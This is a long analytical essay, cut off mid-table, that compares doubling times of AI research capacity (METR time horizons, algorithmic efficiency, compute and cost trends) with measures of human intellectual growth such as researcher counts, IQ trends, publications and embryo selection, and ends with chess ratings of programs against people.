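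A more serious objection is that many weak researchers may not add up to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research labour simply added up, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI system.

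The problem also arises when AI can do only part of the work. Suppose AI can do half of every researcher's job. With unlimited AI help, a team of ten people could spend all their time on the other half and work as fast as a team of twenty. The AI then adds the research effort of ten people, and further doubling the number of copies doesn't increase it. Tadepalli's model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them.

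This objection is much weaker once AI systems match the best researchers at everything research requires, because each extra copy then adds a researcher as good as Radford rather than a student. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe parity as the point when AI systems can collectively do almost all the intellectual work in research, so the objection only slightly weakens the growth rate they give for the period after parity.

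After that point, counting copies may understate AI's growth, since developers could run smarter systems rather than more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Ord calls growth in the number of equally able AI researchers a "labour explosion". He regards models of it as a lower bound on what could happen if AI also became more intelligent.

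Before AI can do nearly all research tasks, the count is much less reliable. Saying that AI supplies 1 percent of human research effort could mean that it does 1 percent of every kind of research work, or that it does a great deal of a few kinds and none of the rest. In the first case, AI would match human research effort after 6.64 doublings relative to humanity. In the second, extra copies could not bring AI to parity until it learned the missing kinds of work.

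## How fast AI is doubling

Nobody has directly measured how quickly AI research effort doubles, because AI systems still do only some of the work of research. Researchers have instead measured narrower quantities: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, the price of running a model, and the supply of computing power. The doubling times they report range from under three months to about nine months. The most detailed evidence is on task length, which METR measures as a "time horizon".

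### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. It takes about nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and about eight hours to rewrite a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster.

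Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience then attempted most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts and spent 2,529 hours on them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, a kind of average that keeps a few very slow people from dominating the result. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

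Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run code and use other tools. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Tasks with a continuous score have a pass mark based on human performance.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline for each model. In terms of odds, the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, so h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

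Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks roughly a fifth as long as their 50 percent horizon, which makes β about 0.86. This model would succeed at 97 percent of two-minute tasks, 80 percent of 24-minute tasks, 36 percent of four-hour tasks and 12 percent of 20-hour tasks.

These rates are averages over tasks that vary widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

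The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Exponential growth looks straight on such a plot, and the slope gives the number of doublings per year. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a definite date, but the exponential fitted much better.

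### The estimates from 2025 and 2026

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or just under seven months, for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The newest model, o3, was well above the trend line, which suggested that growth had sped up since 2024.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the doubling time on the old and new sets for three starting dates.

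| Models included | Old task set | New task set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the earliest models, so the 2019 figure for the new set combines new measurements with old ones. In the other rows, the new tasks cut the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, because they lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. The horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 percent. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the original ones, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

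The start date affects the estimated doubling time more than the task set does. Counting from 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the estimate by 55 percent on the new tasks. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described the same pattern the previous August, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A later start date better captures a real change of pace, but it leaves fewer models, so one unusually good or bad score changes the slope of the trend line more.

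*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Publicly available models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

After the January revision, the essay *METR Time Horizons* had already put growth at about tenfold per year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, but the November estimate does not yet show this. The 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January, but the tasks had changed again, so the difference is weak evidence of a slowdown.

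### A calculation from two points

A reader can check the November figure against two horizons. The leading model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and 20 months later the longest was 27 hours. Since log2(27) is about 4.75, the horizon doubled 4.75 times:

20 months / 4.75 doublings = 4.2 months per doubling

If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from exactly one hour, it would have reached about 47 hours.

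The two answers differ because the calculation uses only the first and last scores, while a fitted line also uses the models in between. Either score may be above or below the line by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the one-hour horizon, has a 95 percent interval of 32 to 106 minutes on the January task set. Starting from 32 minutes gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, and starting from 106 minutes gives 5.1 months. The change of tasks between the two dates could also have raised or lowered the result.

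Estimates of the doubling time are even less stable when the scores are closer together in time. The jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, implies a doubling time of two months. The rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November implies a doubling time of nearly eight months. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is far too wide to support either estimate.

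One score can easily mislead, as Cotra's forecast shows. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. That seemed much too conservative after the Opus 4.6 result, but in November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

### Reliability and human timings

A 50 percent success rate is too low for most practical work, so a stricter threshold might seem to give a slower trend. In METR's data it hardly does. Setting the odds in the curve to 4 to 1 gives the 80 percent horizon:

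80 percent horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

As long as β stays about the same from model to model, the 80 percent horizon is a constant fraction of the 50 percent horizon, so both double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days at 80 percent and 207 days at 50 percent, with the 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter.

Requiring AI to succeed 80 percent of the time, rather than half the time, delays when it meets the threshold but doesn't lengthen the doubling time. Ord calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that in about 14 months, or two doublings, AI will succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks where it now succeeds half the time. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the delay is about seven months.

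Requiring much higher reliability shortens the horizon far more. With β at 0.86, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks shorter than about eight minutes. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend but has not been able to check. Checking would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

Errors in the human timings have much the same effect. If people could do every task in half the time METR recorded, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. On METR's own code, its contractors took five to 18 times as long as its engineers, and Kwa and colleagues found that AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same factor applied to long tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.5 hours of work for someone who already knew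 the project. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would make up that difference in eight to 15 months.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in the human timings in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR's standard method treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores people who tried and failed. Counting the failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

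An error that varies with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy ones, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, may instead exaggerate the growth. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on it, against 143 days for models from the same period on their own tasks. They suggest that the people who labelled the problems may have underestimated how long contractors would take on the easier ones, which would make early models look worse than they were.

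Some doublings of the time horizon would be harder than others even if the task timings were perfect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost as METR assumes. A tenfold increase in the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

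This complicates the evidence that growth has sped up. On METR's January task set, the horizon rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Much of that growth was in the easy range. The later doublings, from one hour to 27 hours, were entirely above that range, so Fithian's result gives no reason to discount them.

### Whether the trend applies to real work

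METR has repeatedly run short of tasks hard enough for the best models. People had attempted only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes that set as already nearly saturated. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on it were unreliable. In March 2026, after publishing the January doubling times, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. The harder tasks it used in November partly address the shortage.

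Adding more tasks of the same kind would not settle how far the results apply to other work. METR stresses that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, because they come with complete instructions and a computer can mark the answers. The human times are for people new to a project, such as recent hires. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do the day's work of an experienced employee, who has to deal with colleagues and use unwritten knowledge.

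Automatic grading can also be too lenient. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified problems. The code passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

These problems clearly lower AI's performance, but there is less evidence that they slow its improvement. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them at about the same rate as on the less messy ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less reliable data than for software. It found similar exponential trends, although the horizons differed widely between areas.

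Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both the level and the growth rate are much lower in practice. Naam compared the METR horizons expected of OpenAI's and Google's models with figures the companies had published about their internal AI use. METR had not measured all of these models, so Naam inferred their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

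A constant factor of 33 would add another delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the doubling time for real research work is longer than METR's. Four months of data from one company is too little to show how much longer, and some of the gap could come from converting index scores into horizons.

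### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers more than software. According to its September 2026 analysis, the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This rate can't be converted into a doubling time.

The index and METR's results can still be consistent. If a time horizon doubles every 3.6 months while the index rises by 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about four index points. A relationship of this kind lets Naam convert index scores into horizons.

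The index can also show whether progress has sped up, if its points represent similar amounts of progress at every level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have gained points about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

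Any speed-up may not extend to all intellectual work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all of which focus mainly on programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted those fields, where computers can check the answers. A fourth measure showed no similar acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change in training methods. A doubling time for programming could therefore underestimate the doubling time for research that depends on experiments or on judgement that nobody can check quickly.

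### Algorithmic efficiency

Horizons and index scores measure what AI systems achieve regardless of the resources used, while algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation they need to achieve it. If a new model matches an older one after training with a sixth of the computation, efficiency has risen sixfold.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) judged performance by how well models predicted text, and estimated that efficiency had risen about threefold a year, doubling every 7.6 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which compares models by benchmark scores, estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months. Over two years, the lower estimate implies a ninefold gain and the higher one a 36-fold gain.

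The two works measure performance differently, so the higher estimate does not prove that progress became faster. Much recent training teaches models to solve problems after they have learned to predict text, and this can raise benchmark scores without improving text prediction. In *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly argues that text prediction misses much of what makes models capable.

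Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

This matters for outside estimates of efficiency, which depend on knowing how much computation each model used. Suppose researchers believe a new model used ten times the computation of an old one, when it used only five times. They will credit too much of the improvement to computation and underestimate the gain in efficiency by a factor of two. Exaggerating every model's computation by the same factor would not affect the comparison, but if public estimates have been more exaggerated for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has grown faster than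 it appears.

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can use a great deal of it on experiments even when each model's final training run is fairly small.

### How two trends make 25-fold growth

Training efficiency affects how quickly developers can produce a better model, but AI research effort depends on how many copies of a model they can run. That number depends on how much computing power each copy needs and how much is available in total. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the trends in these two quantities.

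The tenfold annual fall in cost is a halving every 3.6 months, which matches the doubling time of METR's time horizon only by coincidence. The 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power is a doubling about every nine months.

A tenfold yearly fall in cost doubles the number of copies 3.32 times a year, and 2.5-fold yearly growth in the supply of computing power adds another 1.32 doublings. Together they make 4.64 doublings a year, or one every 2.6 months. Falling cost accounts for more than 70 percent of them. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, the number of copies would still double every 3.6 months. If cost fell only threefold a year while the supply kept growing, the number would double every 4.1 months.

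The tenfold fall is the less certain of the two trends. Developers have achieved it by making existing abilities cheaper, and it might slow for models that can do everything a human researcher does. Such models may need to reason at length about each problem, and there might be fewer easy savings to find.

Prices can also overstate savings in computation. A model becomes cheaper to run partly because chips deliver more computation per dollar, but cheaper chips also help increase the total supply of computing power, so using the price trend would count some of the same progress twice. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, a tenfold fall in price reflects only about a sevenfold saving in computation. The number of copies would then grow 18-fold a year instead of 25-fold, doubling every 2.9 months, so the error would be modest.

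MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure also assumes that research keeps a constant share of the computing power used to run models. If customers' demand for AI grew faster than the supply, the share left for research could shrink. Companies could instead move computing power from customers to research, which would make research effort grow faster for a while.

Multiplying the 25-fold figure by METR's tenfold annual growth would be a mistake, because developers cannot use the same efficiency gain both to run more copies of a model and to run a more capable one.

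The table converts the annual rates into doubling times, which makes the measures easier to compare. None of the measures covers the whole of AI's intellectual capacity.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, old task set | 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | Self-contained software tasks, very few of them long |
| Time horizon, January 2026 task set | 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | Estimated human times for most of the long tasks |
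| Time horizon, November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | Public models up to November 2026 | Uncertain link to messy, real-world work |
| Algorithmic efficiency, from text prediction | 7.6 months | Models up to 2023 | Misses gains that text prediction does not reflect |
| Algorithmic efficiency, from benchmarks | 4.6 months | Models up to 2025 | Depends on outside estimates of training computation |
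| Cost of running a model of fixed ability | Halves in 3.6 months | Trend as of 2025 | May not hold for models that match human researchers |
| Computing power for running models | 9 months | Trend as of 2025 | Requires continued investment in chips |
| AI research effort at fixed ability | 2.6 months | Projection from the two 2025 trends | Assumes both trends last until parity and beyond |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | None (about 14 points a year) | Since September 2024 | No true zero |

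## How fast human intellectual capacity grows

So far, the comparison has measured human intellectual development only by the supply of researchers, which grows by at most 4 percent a year. The term can also mean the ability of an individual brain, test scores, the amount of published science or the output of the world economy. These grow at very different rates, and test scores have recently fallen in some countries.

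### Brains and test scores

A baby born today has much the same brain as one born a century ago. Evolution works over many generations, so over decades the brain's doubling time is effectively infinite, as Kurzweil assumed. The mental skills people learn change faster, and intelligence tests measure part of that change.

Intelligence test scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. According to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, two large meta-analyses found a rise of about three IQ points a decade. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports worldwide gains between 1909 and 2013 of about 35 points in fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and 25 points in crystallised intelligence (acquired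 knowledge).

Test publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, so the Flynn effect shows only when the same people take an old edition and a new one. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) examines two such comparisons for the Wechsler tests, the most widely used in the world. In one, 186 Americans aged 16 to 90 took the 2008 and 2024 editions of the adult test. In the other, 98 sixteen-year-olds took the new adult test and an earlier children's test. Both comparisons showed a rise of only 1.2 points a decade. The samples are small, but their agreement makes a real slowdown more likely.

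Elsewhere the trend has reversed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose until the mid-1990s, when their arithmetic and vocabulary began to decline sharply. In *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*, Sawchuk (2026) reported that 15-year-olds in most industrialised countries read less well in 2025 than 15-year-olds did in 2022.

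It is unclear how much of this reflects a change in general ability. *To g or Not to g?* compared American children's scores on the parts of a Wechsler test between 1957 and 1999. The gains varied widely, and the parts most closely tied to general ability did not consistently gain the most. A recent study likewise suggests that the rises and falls in Norwegian scores may owe more to changes in how the tests work and which skills people specialise in than to changes in intelligence.

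IQ has no true zero, so a rise of three points a decade has no doubling time, but the number of people above a fixed score can double. About 2.3 percent of people score above 130. If the bell curve moved up by three points a decade, twice as many would score above 130 after about 15 years. At 1.2 points a decade it would take 39 years, and if scores fell, the number would shrink. This calculation assumes that the gains are real and that everyone shares them equally, which may be wrong. Winter and colleagues describe research on more than 10,000 American adolescents in which scores rose by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70.

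### Researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) for their worldwide ceiling of 4 percent. The paper estimated that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year, doubling about every 16 years. The ceiling is approximate, since it is slightly below the American average and research effort in other countries may have grown faster.

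Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a much higher rate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They write that the number of researchers in the United States grew 100-fold in seven decades, citing Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), the published version of the same work. A 100-fold rise is 6.64 doublings, which would mean one every 10.5 years, or growth of 6.8 percent a year. At 4.3 percent a year, the same rise would take about 109 years.

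The two figures cannot both describe the same quantity over the same period. For the 23-fold rise, Bloom and colleagues estimated how many researchers could have been hired each year by dividing national spending on research and development, plus spending on software, books, music and films, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. An actual count of people employed in research covers a narrower group, which probably grew faster because it started from a much smaller base. Growth also differs by field. Research effort on computer chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, doubling about every ten years.

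Dividing by wages has the advantage of accounting for differences in ability, which a headcount does not reflect. If universities and companies hire the best people first, later recruits are less able and earn less, so each adds less to the total.

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only if a larger share of people go into research. World population grows by about 1 percent a year, which would double it in 70 years, but the rate is falling.

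### Publications and output

Published papers give a longer record than counts of researchers. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases reaching back to the seventeenth century and found that the total number of publications had grown by 4.1 percent a year, doubling every 17.3 years. By period, the doubling time was 24.5 years up to the end of the Napoleonic wars, 12.6 years during the Industrial Revolution, 18.7 years between 1881 and 1952, and 14 years since then.

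An earlier analysis with the same title shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the data. Bornmann and Mutz (2014) counted the papers in the Web of Science database for each year from 1980 to 2012 and found that the annual number doubled about every 24 years. They then counted the works those papers cited, by year of publication, and found that this number doubled about every nine years from the period between the world wars onwards.

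The Web of Science figure probably understates growth, because the database covers only part of the literature and can miss growth elsewhere. The figure based on citations is probably too high, because scientists lose interest in old work. If few people today cite papers from 1930, counting citations will make it seem that fewer papers were published that year than actually were. The 14-year figure from the four combined databases avoids the citation problem and reduces the coverage problem.

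World output, adjusted for inflation, has grown by roughly 3 percent a year in recent decades, a rate that doubles it about every 23 years. Output includes much besides intellectual work, and its growth over longer periods has been far from steady. Inflation can also badly distort growth figures. Bornmann and colleagues compared British science with British output in current prices, and their series shows output growing by more than 14 percent a year from 1969 to 1987, much of it from inflation.

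| Measure | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Individual brain | About zero | Effectively infinite |
| People above a fixed IQ of 130, if scores rise 3 points a decade | Varies | About 15 years at first |
| The same, if scores rise 1.2 points a decade | Varies | About 39 years at first |
| American research effort since the 1930s | 4.3 percent | 16 years |
| American researchers, from a 100-fold rise in 70 years | 6.8 percent | 10.5 years |
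| World population | 1 percent | 70 years |
| Publications since 1952, four databases | 5.1 percent | 14 years |
| Papers in the Web of Science, 1980 to 2012 | 3 percent | 24 years |
| Cited works since the period between the wars | 8 percent | 9 years |
| World output | 3 percent | 23 years |

Even the shortest of these, nine years, is 30 times as long as the 3.6 months AI's time horizon now takes to double. If AI research effort started at 1 percent of the human total and doubled every 2.6 months, it would match human effort after 17 or 18 months, whether human effort doubled every 10.5 years or every 70. If AI effort instead doubled every five years, it would take 36 years to match human effort that doubled every 70 years, and 63 years to match human effort that doubled every 10.5.

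### Why more researchers do not mean proportionally more progress

The number of researchers measures the input to science. To compare this input with the output, Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing exponentially forever.

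"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity in the United States, measured as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort, had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years. Research effort had risen 23-fold, while the growth rate of technology had fallen by a factor of just under two. The country therefore has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep technology growing at the same rate.

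Research productivity has also fallen within single fields. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Research productivity halved every seven or 11 years for corn yields, depending on the measure, and every 20 years for new types of drug. But it rose by one measure for cotton, and some kinds of cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining, so progress in a field may get easier for a while before it gets harder.

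Bloom and colleagues use a growth model like MacAskill and Moorhouse's, but with no allowance for duplicated work. The number of researchers needed to maintain a given growth rate is therefore proportional to the level of technology raised to the power β. They estimate β at 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the American economy as a whole. Doubling the density of chips thus raises the number of researchers needed by only 15 percent, while doubling the technology of the whole economy raises it more than tenfold. Productivity in chip research still fell quickly because chip density doubled so many times.

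Progress is therefore much slower than the growth in research effort. American research effort doubled about every 16 years, but the economy's productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year, a rate that takes 47 years to double it. In this model, long-run technological growth equals the growth of research effort divided by β. If the number of researchers grew only as fast as world population, at 1 percent a year, technology would eventually grow by about 0.3 percent a year and take more than two centuries to double.

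None of this helps humans keep pace with AI, because AIs doing research would be looking for the same discoveries and would find the same ones hard. The ratio of AI's research effort to humanity's stays the same.

### What could speed people up

The easiest way to increase human research effort is to bring more people into research. The world has roughly ten million researchers, about one person in 800. If their number grew by 4 percent a year while the population grew by 1 percent, their share of the population would take 79 years to rise tenfold. A shortage of people therefore need not stop the present trend soon.

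Expanding the share of people who do research more quickly would give only a one-time gain. A sudden tenfold increase would be equal to 3.3 doublings, which AI would match in less than nine months if it doubled every 2.6 months, or in about 17 years if it doubled every five years. Many of the new researchers would also be less able or less interested than those who already choose the work.

Better education could make each researcher more productive, but researchers also have more to learn than they used to. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams. Jones's explanation was that it takes people longer and longer to learn enough to add something new.

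Embryo selection would change ability itself. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much parents using in vitro fertilisation could raise a child's IQ by choosing the embryo with the best genetic prediction. They assumed that the predictable differences between embryos from the same parents have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing one embryo in ten gives

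1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 IQ points

Selecting one embryo out of two would add 4.2 IQ points, and selecting one out of 100 would add 18.8. Going from ten embryos to 100 would add only about seven points. These estimates depend on much better genetic predictions than anyone could make in 2014.

If every child gained 11.5 IQ points, the share of people above today's 130 would rise from 2.3 percent to about 11 percent. That nearly fivefold increase would be huge by human standards, but it is only a little over two doublings, and the children would need about 25 years to grow up and train. In that time, even AI that doubled every five years would grow 32-fold. Shulman and Bostrom also discussed repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory. This could give much larger gains without waiting for each generation to mature, but the children born at the end would still have to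 grow up.

Direct brain-computer connections, which Hawking recommended, would avoid this delay because adults could use them. Chan and colleagues mention a more speculative possibility, that AI could speed up the development of connections that let people think and coordinate much faster. The growth of human ability would then depend on the growth of AI.

### People who work with AI

AI already speeds up the growth of human intellectual capacity to some extent, because researchers use it. The formula for parity treats the doubling times of AI and human capacity as independent, but if AI makes people more productive, faster growth in AI also means faster growth in what people can do.

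Controlled studies disagree about how much AI raises productivity. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave college-educated professionals short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work about 18 percent higher. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

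The tasks explain some of the difference. A short piece of writing needs little background knowledge, while the programmers already knew their projects far better than the AI did. The tools have also improved. In its 2026 progress report, METR wrote that newer models probably speed up experienced programmers, but that its method could no longer measure by how much. Some programmers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to save them so much time. Leaving out those cases makes AI look less useful than it is. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was no longer a good measure of how much they got done.

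It's unclear how much of any such gain to credit to the humans and how much to the AI. Suppose ten researchers using AI do as much as fifteen could without it, and that the AI can't finish any research alone. There are at least three ways to divide the credit for their output.

| What counts as human effort | Human total | AI total | What parity means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything people do, with or without AI | 15 | 0 | AI working alone matches people who use AI |
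| Only what people could do without AI | 10 | 5 | AI doubles what people can do |
| Only what each side can do alone | 10 | 0 | AI working alone matches people without AI |

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity as the point at which AI contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. AI could reach parity by helping human researchers, even if it couldn't do any research alone. For example, an AI that instantly did half of every researcher's job would double research effort and so reach parity.

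Pulling far ahead is much harder by this measure. If AI does a share s of the work instantly, total effort is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). For AI's contribution to be 100 times the human one, s must be about 99 percent. So AI could reach parity fairly early, then plateau for a long time if the last few tasks prove difficult to automate.

The definition also credits AI with output that people could be credited with too. Without AI, the ten researchers' output would fall from 15 to 10, but without the researchers it would fall to zero. By this measure, AI contributes 5 and people contribute 15, although the total is only 15. This overlap disappears once AI can do research alone, because the total is then the sum of what people and AI each produce.

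AI can hardly pull ahead of humans if everything people do with AI counts as human. Anyone with access to the best AI system can let it work alone and achieve at least as much as it does, provided that human involvement doesn't make the results worse. But this "human" effort would soon consist almost entirely of AI's work. With 25-fold annual growth, the unaided human share of total research effort would fall from a half at parity to 4 percent after one year and less than 0.2 percent after two. The doubling-time argument would therefore still show that people's own contribution becomes a tiny part of the whole, though not that AI outperforms people who use it.

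Comparing unaided humans with unaided AI keeps the two curves as separate as possible, but it leaves out how people actually work. Tools can also make the unaided human curve fall. One explanation for the decline in Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic is that people now rely on digital tools to calculate. Those conscripts may be worse at arithmetic on paper and still get more calculations right in daily life.

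MacAskill and Moorhouse's method is the most useful of the three for judging whether AI would overtake human intellectual development, because it does not count AI's contribution as human. Counting it that way would put AI on both sides of the comparison. Skills that people learn from AI and keep when it is switched off, as some Go players have done, should still count as human.

AI progress also depends on people, who still do much of the work of improving AI. Chan and colleagues argue that it would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer human researchers. But AI's growth can exceed the 4 percent growth in the world's supply of researchers. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of the roughly ten million researchers, so they can expand much faster than science as a whole by hiring people away from other work.

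## What happened after machines passed people in chess, Go and mathematics

People also improved the chess programs, and no program designed its successor, so chess is a possible test of whether machines keep pulling ahead after parity without improving themselves. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50 percent of the recent rise in ratings to faster hardware and the rest to better algorithms. Both programs and people have decades of Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated player.

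### Chess ratings since the 1970s

From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. The table compares the top program on its year-end list with the leading human rating. The 1978 program predates the list and earned its rating in American tournaments. Up to 1997, the human figure is the rating of a leading player at the time. From 2006, it is the highest rating anyone had ever reached, which slightly understates the programs' lead.

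| Year | Program | Program's rating | Leading human rating | Program's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.6 | 2040 | About 2700 | About −660 |
| 1985 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 1827 | 2715 | −888 |
| 1989 | Mephisto Portorose | 2027 | 2775 | −748 |
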